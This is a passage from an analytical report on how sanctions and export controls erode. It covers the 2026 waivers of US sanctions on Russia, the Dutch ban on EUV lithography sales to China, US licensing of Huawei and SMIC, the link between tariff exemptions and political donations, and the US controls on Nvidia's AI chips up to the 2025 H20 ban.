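American sanctions on Russia weakened much more in 2026, mostly through general licences, which are published permissions that let anyone make certain types of otherwise forbidden transactions without applying for an individual licence.

Oil prices surged after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. On 13 March the Treasury licensed purchases of Russian oil already at sea, which The Kyiv Independent's *US lifts sanctions on Russian nationals, Russia-linked entities* said could bring the Kremlin $150 million a day. Asian governments short of fuel lobbied for extensions (The Moscow Times, 2026), and the Treasury granted two. It let the licence lapse on 17 June, when prices had fallen sharply.

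Congress then tried to make the sanctions harder to relax. The Senate passed the Lindsey Graham Act by 86 votes to 11. The act codified the presidential orders behind the sanctions of the 2020s, required new sanctions on Russian banks and officials, and authorised tariffs of up to 100 per cent on the largest buyers of Russian energy. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigned for the bill, called the sanctions "hard-to-unwind" because the president would have to certify in writing that a waiver served the national interest. The administration had endorsed the bill in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026).

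Trump signed the Act on 18 September 2026. By October diesel cost $6.31 a gallon, up from $3.65 a year earlier (The National, *US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027*, 2026), and elections were due on 3 November. On 9 October the Treasury licensed trade in Russian diesel. A week later, two days before the Act's main measures were to begin, Trump sent Congress the certificate and waived them. In *The Russian Sanctions Trump just Cancelled* (2026), Grozoubinski went through the Act section by section and concluded that the waiver covered every part that had any effect. The older sanctions remained in force (Cassidy Levy Kent, *Trump Administration Waives Graham Act Sanctions And Tariffs Targeting Russia*, 2026).

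The pressure came from motorists and hauliers, and exporters had little to do with it. Public choice theory predicts that large, scattered groups like these will lose. Fuel may be an exception because every driver sees the price and voters blame the president for it. But the relief was small. CBS News' *Trump faces bipartisan backlash over waiving Russia sanctions* calculated that the first 300,000 tons of Russian diesel equalled just over half a day of American consumption. Trump had also grown impatient with Ukraine, so a change of aims may explain the decision just as well as fuel prices do.

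Miyares, in *Inside the legal design of America's Russia sanctions U-turn*, gives a reason to doubt that fuel prices alone explain the diesel licence. The earlier licences lasted about a month each and covered only oil already loaded. The diesel licence runs for six months and covers sales anywhere in the world, which helps Russia more than American drivers. Miyares also argues that a 2022 statute still bans Russian energy imports into the United States, so an importer who relied on the licence could lose the cargo and the ship.

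The Treasury has treated the oil company Lukoil similarly. It imposed sanctions on the company in October 2025, and Lukoil put its foreign business up for sale. Fakti's *US extends Lukoil assets deadline until November 21* reports that sales to the trading house Gunvor and the investment group Carlyle both failed because they lacked American approval. The Treasury has kept extending the licences that let the business operate while Lukoil looks for a buyer.

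| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What governments have loosened |
|---|---|---|
| EU economic sanctions, including bans on dual-use exports | In force until 31 July 2027 | Pipeline oil has been exempt since 2022, and some gas shipping since July 2026. |
| EU price cap on Russian crude | $44 a barrel until July 2027 | Nothing. The EU suspended an automatic increase. |
| American sanctions under the orders of 2014 and 2022 | In force | Anyone may trade Russian diesel until 7 April 2027. |
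| American sanctions on Lukoil, 2025 | In force | Foreign petrol stations may operate until 25 April 2027, and sale talks may run until 19 December 2026. |
| American ban on Russian energy imports, 2022 | In force | The diesel licence conflicts with it. |
| Graham Act sanctions and tariffs, 2026 | Waived indefinitely | They never took effect. |

Yalcin and colleagues found that the sanctions have reduced Russia's trade with the countries that impose them. The sanctions have also made Western components more expensive and slower to obtain. They have not ended the war, and traders in third countries have replaced part of what Russia lost.

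### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The smallest feature it can print in one exposure is roughly

feature size = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the printing process. The best older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and focus it through water, which gives an aperture of 1.35. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard model has an aperture of 0.33. If k is 0.3 for both, the DUV machine can print features of about 43 nanometres and the EUV machine about 12. Chipmakers can get finer features from DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra exposure costs money and adds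 errors.

EUV light is hard to produce. A laser strikes droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with extremely smooth mirrors made by the German firm Zeiss. ASML worked on the technology for about two decades and spent more than €6 billion on it, with help from Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which bought shares in the company in 2012. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up, and ASML has been the only maker of EUV machines ever since.

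The Netherlands granted ASML a licence in 2018 to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied the Dutch government to stop the sale and raised it with Prime Minister Mark Rutte's delegation at the White House in July 2019. The licence had expired at the end of June, before ASML shipped anything, and the government did not renew it. The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales* states that the Netherlands has never permitted such exports to China, which is correct about deliveries but omits the 2018 licence.

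In June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was reportedly worried that an EUV machine had reached China despite the restrictions. ASML replied that it had never delivered one there, nor any parts made specially for one, according to Reuters' *ASML weist US-Bedenken über Chip-Anlage für China zurück*. Smuggling one would be difficult, because it weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in some 40 containers and needs ASML's engineers to install and maintain it.

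### Older machines and why the EUV ban held

ASML went on selling DUV machines to China. In September 2023 the Dutch government began to require export licences for the more advanced ones, and in January 2024 ASML said it expected to receive none for China that year. Mint's *US-China tech war* puts the expected loss at 10 to 15 per cent of the company's sales there. A year after introducing the requirement, the government extended it to two older models. The trade minister promised to judge each application on its merits, "so this is not an export ban", according to TRT World's *Netherlands is expanding export restrictions for processor chip machines*. ASML expected no financial effect because it already needed American licences for those models.

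ASML's sales to China stayed large. It sent at least €6.5 billion of equipment there in the first nine months of 2024, according to Tweakers' *Reuters*. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that China provided 33 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion. The Dutch foreign ministry does not publish the DUV licences, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly the ministry applies the rule.

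The EUV ban cost far less. If Chinese firms would otherwise have bought ten EUV machines a year at €200 million each, the lost sales would be €2 billion a year, about 6 per cent of ASML's 2025 revenue. The true loss was probably smaller, because chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea bought machines to serve some of the same demand, and in 2021 and 2022 ASML had more orders than it could fill.

Comparing EUV and DUV machines helps to separate the possible reasons why the EUV ban held, because ASML makes both and Washington pressed the Dutch government to restrict exports of both to China. The Dutch government withheld EUV machines completely and has shown little sign of wanting to lift the ban. It accepted only partial limits on DUV machines, and in 2026 it lobbied Congress against the MATCH Act, a bill that would force it to go further. ASML's finance chief said a ban on servicing machines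 in China would cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. American pressure alone therefore does not explain why the Dutch restricted EUV machines more tightly. But EUV machines are also more useful for making advanced military and AI chips, so the Dutch may have weighed the dangers as well as the costs.

American pressure explains how the ban began, since the Dutch had been willing to license the sale the year before. The ban was effective mainly because the manufacturer had no rival, so it could not argue that a competitor would take the order, and no second government had to agree. DUV controls also required Japan's cooperation, because Nikon makes competing machines and other Japanese firms make equipment for later steps in chipmaking. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) describes how the United States persuaded Japan to restrict chipmaking tools in 2023, although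 some officials and executives in Tokyo feared Chinese retaliation and the loss of customers.

The case fits poorly with Bapat and Kwon's claim that governments police their firms less strictly when those firms dominate the target's market. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, yet enforcement has been very strict. But their argument depends on firms facing large losses, and ASML lost little despite its dominance because it had other buyers. Enforcement also took few resources because only a few dozen of these large machines leave one factory each year.

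China has worked around part of the ban. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, has used repeated DUV exposures to make chips that most foreign firms would make with EUV. Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. The ban has almost completely kept EUV machines out of China, but it has been much less effective at denying China the kind of chips those machines are used to make.

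### The three restrictions compared

| | Cuba embargo | EU sanctions on Russia | Dutch ban on EUV sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the sender | Small, and lower for farmers since 2000 | Large and uneven, with exemptions for some members | Small, while older machines still sold well |
| Main defenders | Cuban American voters and property claimants | Governments that fear a Russian attack | The United States and Dutch security officials |
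| Substitutes | Suppliers in every other country | China, Turkey and traders elsewhere | None on sale, though Chinese scientists have a prototype |
| Act needed to end it | A new law, or certification of a transition government | One government's refusal to renew in 2027 | A Dutch export licence |
| Result | No change of government after 64 years | Less trade, but the war continues | No known EUV machine in China |

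Across these cases, the legal step required to end a restriction does not predict whether the restriction works, and only loosely predicts how long it lasts. The Dutch ban is legally the easiest to end and has denied its target the most, while the Cuba embargo is the hardest to end and for decades denied Cuba very little that it could not buy elsewhere. The effect of the legal step is clearer within the United States. Congress had codified both the Cuba embargo and the sanctions in the Graham Act, but the Graham Act let the president decide what the national interest required. Trump set it aside with one certificate, whereas Obama wanted to end the Cuba embargo and could not.

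Commercial losses are not enough to end a restriction either. European firms lost far more in Russia than American farmers lost under the grain embargo, yet the EU's sanctions have lasted more than 12 years. EU governments were reacting to an ongoing war on their border, and most expected to be in danger if Russia won.

In all three cases, the governments imposing the restrictions gave some relief to the sellers or buyers with the strongest complaints. They made exemptions for American farmers in the Cuba case, for Hungarian refiners and Greek shipowners in the Russia case, and for ASML's older machines in the lithography case. Such relief may break up the coalition that would otherwise campaign for repeal, as CoCom's exceptions probably did. Carter's payments to farmers did not, perhaps because they only covered losses, while these exemptions let firms keep trading with the customer.

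The Dutch ban may become harder to defend if the Chinese prototype leads to a usable machine. ASML could then argue that the ban was costing it sales without keeping the technology from China. American computer makers made a similar argument in the 1990s on much weaker evidence.

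## Licensing and lobbying records

American export licensing is almost as secret as the Dutch licensing of ASML's machines, but congressional committees, auditors and a newspaper's lawsuit have made some records public. At best, these records show who asked for relief from a restriction, who got it and which politician intervened. Researchers seldom learn how much the seller then shipped.

### Licences to supply Huawei and SMIC

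BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and the chipmaker SMIC in December 2020. In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release figures on licences for their suppliers. Freifeld and Alper (2021), in *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*, reported that BIS had approved $61 billion of sales to Huawei and nearly $42 billion to SMIC. The figures cover 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021, which includes the end of Donald Trump's first term and the start of Joe Biden's. The outcomes in the table come from a summary by the law firm Foley Hoag, *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*.

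| Outcome | Huawei applications | Huawei value | SMIC applications | SMIC value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 113 | $61.4 billion | 188 | $41.9 billion |
| Returned without action | 48 | $29.8 billion | 17 | $1.2 billion |
| Denied | 2 | $57 million | 1 | $57 million |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee later stressed in *McCaul Oversight Request Examines Effectiveness of New BIS Rules* that BIS had denied less than 1 per cent of the applications. That figure is correct but leaves out the applications BIS returned. Officials return applications that lack information, and exporters may withdraw theirs when they sense opposition. If every return is counted as a denial, BIS denied 31 per cent of the Huawei applications it completed and 9 per cent of the SMIC ones.

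Huawei's two denied applications were worth exactly $2 more than SMIC's single denied application, so BIS probably counted one application under both companies. It may have done the same with some approvals. If so, the combined total of almost $103 billion in Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* is too high.

Freifeld and Alper found that most of the approved licences, 80 of Huawei's 113 and 121 of SMIC's 188, covered ordinary goods that needed a licence only because the buyer was on the list. The review policies also allowed many of these sales. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, BIS generally let suppliers sell to Huawei if their goods did not support 5G, the newest mobile networks. For SMIC, the presumption of denial applied only to items needed specifically to make the most advanced chips.

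Whether the approvals count as erosion depends on the purpose of the listing. A former Trump official told Reuters that the aim was to keep leading-edge technology from the two companies without needlessly hurting other exports. By that standard, most of the licences were consistent with the policy. A member of Congress who wanted to cut both companies off would call them a retreat. The other 33 Huawei licences and 67 SMIC licences matter more to this dispute, but the released figures do not describe what the suppliers sold under them. The figures also omit the suppliers' names, so nobody can use them to test whether the firms with the most to lose got relief most often.

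### Why licensed value exceeds sales

Each licence caps how much the exporter may sell. The Commerce Department said in 2021 that exporters use only about half of their licences, which usually last four years. Applying is free, and a firm that reaches its limit must apply again, so firms have reason to request high limits. Rival suppliers can also get licences for the same order. If two firms each get a licence for a $600 million contract, and the winner ships $450 million before the customer changes its plans, BIS will have approved $1.2 billion for sales of $450 million.

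Huawei said it bought about $11 billion of parts from American companies in 2018, its last full year before the listing. The licences approved in five months were worth more than five times that. Part of the difference comes from a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in 2020 for foreign products made with American technology. BIS (2024) gives the example of an American firm that needs a licence to sell test equipment to a foreign customer because the customer will use it on products for Huawei, even though Huawei will never receive the equipment.

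In 2021, BIS decided on license applications worth nearly $560 billion, while all American goods exports to China came to about $151 billion. Licensed values therefore can't be used to estimate trade, or in the formula for effective denial without data on actual shipments.

Approval rates are also misleading because they leave out sales for which exporters never sought a licence. Replying to later criticism, BIS said exporters mostly apply when they expect to succeed, VnExpress reported. Suppose exporters have 100 possible sales to a listed company and expect officials to refuse 70. They apply for the other 30, and officials approve 27. The approval rate is 90 per cent, but the restriction has stopped 73 of the 100 sales.

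### Licensing for China as a whole

BIS decided 24,048 applications for exports to China in fiscal years 2018 to 2022, about 4,800 a year and 13 per cent of its worldwide total, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024). It approved 17,801 of them, or 74 per cent, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The inspector general's staff examined 76 of the approvals and found none that broke the regulations. This is evidence against large-scale rule-breaking, but the sample was small. If officials had wrongly approved 4 per cent of the licences, or about 700, a random sample of 76 would still contain no violations about once in 20 tries. The auditors checked whether officials had followed the rules, not whether the rules were strict enough.

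From 2018 to 2023, according to the National Law Review, BIS and the other departments approved 2,641 licence applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List, worth about $335 billion. They denied, revoked or returned another 1,293, worth $545 billion. They approved 67 per cent of the applications but only 38 per cent of the value, because the average unsuccessful application was more than three times as large as the average approved one. Either officials were stricter about big sales, or exporters put very high figures on applications that had little chance.

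Politicians have usually cited the figures that suited them. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023), the chairman, Michael McCaul, called it "absolutely astounding" that BIS had approved so much in the first three months of 2022 and denied only 8 per cent of the applications. BIS replied that most of the goods were low-technology.

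The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its account of licensing when the presidency changed. In 2024 it said the surge in applications had given the government unprecedented control over what listed companies could buy. A year later, under Trump, its *FY 2025 Annual Report* accused the Biden administration of "rubber-stamping" more than 2,100 licences for listed companies and said BIS had granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. A fall this steep probably reflects a real tightening, though BIS did not say how many firms had applied. The count also covers only listed buyers, so it would miss licences for AI chips such as Nvidia's H200 that go to other Chinese companies.

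### ZTE's reprieve

Some companies get relief from export restrictions outside the licensing process. ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. In April 2018 BIS found that the company had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and barred it from buying American goods for seven years. ZTE depended on Qualcomm's chips and Google's software, and within four weeks it announced that it had stopped its main operations.

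On 13 May Trump wrote on Twitter that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business, because too many Chinese jobs had been lost. In a June settlement, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American-approved compliance monitors for ten years. BIS lifted the ban in July, three months after imposing it. The Senate had voted 85 to 10 for a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but the final law only stopped federal agencies from buying ZTE's equipment.

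American suppliers had a strong interest in the outcome. Acacia Communications, which makes parts for optical networks, had earned about 30 per cent of its 2017 revenue from ZTE, and Trump mentioned ZTE's purchases from American firms. But he also linked the reprieve to trade talks and said that Xi had asked him to look into the case. A bargain with China, or the hope of one, was more likely the main cause. The grain embargo ended because substitutes had made it pointless, but the ZTE ban had denied the company almost everything it needed. The ban ended soon after it began to work, when ZTE had an urgent reason to ask for relief and Trump was willing to give it.

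### Treasury licences for sanctioned countries

In December 2010 The New York Times published an investigation of licences from the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. Over a decade the office had issued nearly 10,000 licences for business involving countries such as Iran, Sudan and Cuba. The newspaper had sued for the records and waited three years to obtain a list of companies that had received exceptions and the files on just over 100 deals.

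Most came from the 2000 law that let farmers sell food to Cuba. Congress had defined farm goods using an Agriculture Department list that included beer, soda and utility poles. Companies used the exemption to sell cigarettes, hot sauce and chewing gum. Hal Eren, a former adviser at the office, said that officials had debated for a month whether gum was food, decided that it was, and "were probably rolled on that issue by outside forces". American exports to Iran, almost nothing before the law, totaled more than $1.7 billion over the next ten years.

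Stuart Levey, the Treasury official in charge of sanctions, objected that the newspaper had blamed the wrong people. In a letter quoted by the Iran Times, he wrote that Congress required the Treasury to license these sales. He was largely right, because farm groups and other industries had won their relief when Congress wrote the exemption, and the thousands of licences followed from it. In the last quarter of 2010, OFAC reported 393 decisions on farm and medical sales to Iran and Sudan, including 285 new licences and 45 amendments. Levey also pointed out that Iran took only 0.02 per cent of American exports early that year.

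The office had more discretion over other deals, and one file records a politician's intervention. In July 2003 Samuel Liu, who owned a medical-waste plant in Honolulu, ordered 200 electrodes from a Chinese state company. Two days later the US government banned Americans from dealing with that company because of its missile sales. Customs seized the electrodes, and waste piled up at the plant. On 21 November a State Department official recommended refusing Liu a licence because the sanctions expressly ended existing contracts. An aide to Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii called the licensing office the same day, and the senator wrote two days later. The office's director then asked the State Department to reconsider, mentioning the senator's interest. Liu had his licence by 10 December.

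Liu gave Inouye's campaign $2,000 while the electrodes were at sea and another $2,000 two months after the licence. The file is good evidence that the senator's intervention changed the decision, because the State Department reversed itself within days. It is much weaker evidence that the donations led him to intervene. A senator might well help any constituent with medical waste rotting in the sun, and Inouye's spokesman said the donation had played no part.

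### Tariff exemptions and political donations

To isolate the effect of political spending on licensing, researchers need data on many decisions, including refusals, and the names of the applicants. BIS keeps this data confidential, but the government published it for tariff exemptions, a similar kind of relief. When Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, importers could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt a product. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) matched these requests to the applicants' political spending.

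There were 52,747 applications. The researchers kept the 7,015 that came from publicly traded companies and had complete data, of which officials approved 1,022, or 14.6 per cent. They measured donations and lobbying in the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed, so that firms could not have been spending money to escape them. They then estimated a probit model, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once:

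P(approved) = Φ(β₀ + β₁R + β₂D + β₃L + controls)

R and D are the firm's donations to Republicans and Democrats, and L is its lobbying spending, each per million dollars of its assets. Φ is a function that turns any total into a probability. The controls include the firm's size, profits and industry, the type of product, and the government's criteria for relief.

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Cost to a firm with $9 billion in assets | Change in the chance of approval |
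|---|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | About $54,000 | +3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | About $16,000 | −3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying | About $92,000 | +2.15 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely firms differ. Assets of $9 billion are close to the median for the applications. Fotak and colleagues also found that an approval raised the value of the median firm by about $51 million. At that value, an extra 3.94 percentage points in the chance of approval would be worth about $2 million on a single application, for $54,000 in donations.

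The researchers argue that the donation results point to favours. Lobbyists may help their firms by giving officials useful information, they say, but information cannot explain why officials would turn down firms that had supported the other party. They estimate that political spending added 94 approvals to the about 928 that firms would have got anyway.

Donors may still differ from other firms in ways the model misses, although the results held when the researchers left out particular states and industries. Another finding is doubtful. The researchers report that officials "virtually never" exempted products in China's main industrial plan, and that this official criterion mattered more than anything else, but their own averages put 62 per cent of the approved applications, more than 600, in that category. The donation results have the same signs when the model leaves out this criterion.

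An export licence resembles a tariff exemption in that a firm asks the executive branch for relief that other firms may not get, and officials apply loose criteria. But four departments review an export application, while the Trade Representative alone decided on these tariff exemptions. A tariff exemption also covers everyone who imports the product, whereas a licence helps one seller. Domestic producers often fight a tariff exemption, while an exporter's main opponents are usually defence officials. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013), a study of earlier tariff suspensions, treats the producers' objections as information that can sway Congress.

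Fotak and colleagues also examined exemptions from the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs, but there they found no relation between donations and approval. This is the closest comparison to export licensing because BIS, part of the Commerce Department, ran the exemption process, under an inspector general's oversight. BIS's export licensing may therefore be less open to political favours than the China tariff programme was, although a few licences worth billions could tempt a politician more than thousands of steel requests. The Cato Institute cautions in its summary of the research that the findings come from a single administration.

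### What controls cost American suppliers

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues measured the losses that give exporters a reason to lobby. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to its lists and used a commercial database to find those organisations' American suppliers. They then compared each supplier with similar-sized firms in the same industry that also sold to China, but not to the listed customers.

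In the 20 days after a customer's listing under export controls, the supplier's share price fell about 2.5 per cent more than market movements would predict. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier and totalled about $130 billion for all 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent relative to similar firms. Banks also lent them less and charged more for the loans. The suppliers did not find enough new customers in America or allied countries to make up for the Chinese ones.

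The $130 billion is a one-time fall in market value. It reflects investors' guesses about many years of profit, so it is not comparable to a single year's sales. It is also an average loss multiplied by the number of suppliers, and a few very large companies could account for much of it. The study does not estimate the value of any gain in security.

Its findings on trade suggest that the Entity List had an effect despite generous licensing. Suppliers ended relations with listed Chinese customers and also with unlisted ones, probably because they feared that goods would be resold or that BIS would list more companies. A restriction can thus deny the target more than its wording requires. The listed Chinese companies replaced some of the lost supply by finding new suppliers at home, and foreign firms that already sold to them earned more revenue.

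Some of the loss falls on people who will never lobby, such as investors in mutual funds. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that funds holding the suppliers' shares had lower returns after new controls.

### The chip industry's lobbying

American law requires companies to report their lobbying spending every quarter. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* cites these filings and reports that Nvidia spent $90,000 in 2022 and nearly $5 million in 2025. The number of its lobbyists rose from 4 to 34. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose board includes Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spent $1.8 million in 2025, the most in its history. Together the two spent less than $7 million that year, so the $10.5 million campaign that CBS News describes must cover a longer period or include other organisations.

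Other organisations pressed for tighter rules. The AI developer Anthropic publicly supported stronger chip controls in 2025 and reported spending roughly $3 million on lobbying on all subjects. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also campaigned for stronger controls. Amazon and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's largest buyers, reportedly backed a bill that would have helped them by letting American customers buy advanced chips ahead of Chinese ones. Kaempfer and Lowenberg would call this a "base" interest in a restriction. The export controls of the 1980s and 1990s had few corporate supporters of this kind.

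The filings cannot show how much Nvidia spent lobbying on export controls, because a company reports one total for all the subjects it lobbies on. It also does not have to say which side it took. The filings leave out much influence as well. For example, a chief executive who meets the president need not register as a lobbyist unless lobbying takes up at least a fifth of his work for the company over three months. Nearly $5 million is also a trivial sum for Nvidia, about 0.2 per cent of its revenue in China in three months of 2026.

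A researcher who compared lobbying spending with the strictness of export rules year by year might wrongly conclude that lobbying makes rules stricter, because companies spend most when they feel most threatened. Nvidia's lobbying, for example, intensified after the Biden administration tightened the chip rules in December 2024.

Donations are also a poor guide to lawmakers' positions on export controls. The association's political fund gave McCaul $11,000 between 2016 and 2026, more than it gave any other member of Congress. He was the committee's leading critic of licences for Huawei and SMIC, and pushed for the figures to be released. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who received $2,500, supported the release in 2023.

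People who dealt with Teter offered more direct evidence. Two of them told CBS News that he sometimes called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the head of BIS, Jeff Kessler, several times a day. A former Commerce official said colleagues believed these efforts had shifted the department's priority from national security to Nvidia's success. Most of these sources are anonymous, and at least one described angry confrontations with Teter. Nvidia replied that he was forthright and respectful, and that the company worked to comply with the rules. The licensing officers' recommendations from before and after his calls would be better evidence, but the Commerce Department keeps them confidential.

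## The controls on AI chips from October 2022 to summer 2026

The rules that Nvidia lobbied to change cover the chips used to train AI models and to run them (inference). Both tasks consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and Nvidia dominates the market for chips that do this quickly.

In August 2022 the Biden administration told Nvidia privately that it needed licences to sell China its two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100. On 7 October it published a general rule. The Wire China reports that officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, which was about to enter full production. The Netherlands and Japan had not yet agreed to restrict chipmaking machines, and Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said that acting alone would show them the United States had "skin in the game". Both had agreed by the end of January 2023. Martin's theory predicts that a leading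 country can win over allies by accepting costs first, but both governments also wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

### How the rules measure a chip

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), an exporter needed a licence to send China any chip that met two conditions at once. The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it scored at least 4,800 on a measure that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP):

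TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

A typical AI chip can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so its score is the same either way and the seller cannot lower it by quoting a different format. Exporters must use the theoretical maximum speed and, if the formats give different scores, the highest one. Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit operations give these scores for three of its chips:

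A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992

H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

H200: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The A100 exceeded the processing limit by 4 per cent and exactly met the limit on data exchange, so BIS had evidently set the limits to cover it. Officials reviewed most licence applications under a presumption of denial. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology, so it applied to the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips.

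### Chips designed to fit the rules

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing one. It slowed the data link on the A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the silicon as basically identical to the originals, although the H800 was also slower at the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use. The table includes two chips that Nvidia introduced later.

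| Chip | TPP | Data link (gigabytes a second) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No, until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The slower link was a handicap because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Skilled engineers could partly make up for it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s and reorganised the work to suit the slower link.

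The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it acknowledged that chips below the old limits were still useful for training AI with military applications. It dropped the condition on data links, so a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 needed a licence whatever the speed of its links.

The new rule also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Without this limit, a manufacturer could have split a powerful design into smaller chips and sold them together. A quarter of an H100, for example, would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would be about 19, the same as the whole chip's.

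Exporters could ship a range of weaker chips if they notified BIS and officials did not object within 25 days. The rule did not cover most chips for gaming computers. BIS also extended the licence requirement to many other countries and to Chinese companies' operations abroad, so that buyers could not order chips through a foreign subsidiary.

The departments had argued for months over where to set the new limit. An anonymous official told The Wire China that the Commerce Department, under Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, and that the other three departments and the White House refused. Commerce's duty to promote exports may have influenced the proposal. Raimondo took a harder line in public. Fortune (2023) reported that she told an audience in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limit, she would control it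 "the very next day".

By then Nvidia had designed three more chips for China, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). The Economist's *Picking losers* called Raimondo's threat bombastic, because her department had needed a year to deal with the previous redesign. The department did not control exports of the H20, the most powerful of the new chips, while she was in charge.

The H20 fell just below the rule's limits. The weaker band began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so its TPP was 32 points too low for the first limit and its density was too low for the second. Nvidia gave it much less processing power than the H100 but faster memory. Memory speed matters a great deal in inference, because a chip has to read a model's internal numbers from memory repeatedly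 as it writes an answer. TPP doesn't measure memory speed, so a chip with a low TPP could still be very good at running a finished model.

These redesigns kept the early cost of the controls down. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent. Like CoCom's exceptions, the legal sales probably made the restriction easier for the company to tolerate. Nvidia still lobbied against it. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that the company had wanted no limit at all, and that it might have done better by helping to decide where to set one.

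### Memory chips and country tiers

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. Huawei needed them to build its Ascend AI chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says American officials were slow to restrict this memory, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile it. The same rule widened American authority over foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

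The AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, would have controlled AI chips worldwide. It sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost nothing, and those in the middle tier had limits. The default limit for each middle-tier country was a total TPP of 790 million through the end of 2027, or about 49,900 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,832). Companies that accepted security conditions could buy more.

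Officials had written the rule because they feared China was obtaining chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia called it a "regulatory morass". David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, argued that the United States should stop diversion to China without limiting legitimate sales elsewhere. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was repealing the rule. A study of how long restrictions last would probably miss this case, because the main limits never took effect.

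### The H20 ban and its reversal

The success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 strengthened demands to control the H20. Some people in Washington thought R1 proved that the controls had failed. Others replied that DeepSeek had used chips it could no longer legally buy, and that the next step was to limit the chips China would need to run such models at scale.

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to export the H20 and chips of similar performance. The same day it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent, shortly after China began restricting exports of seven rare earths. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion on H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

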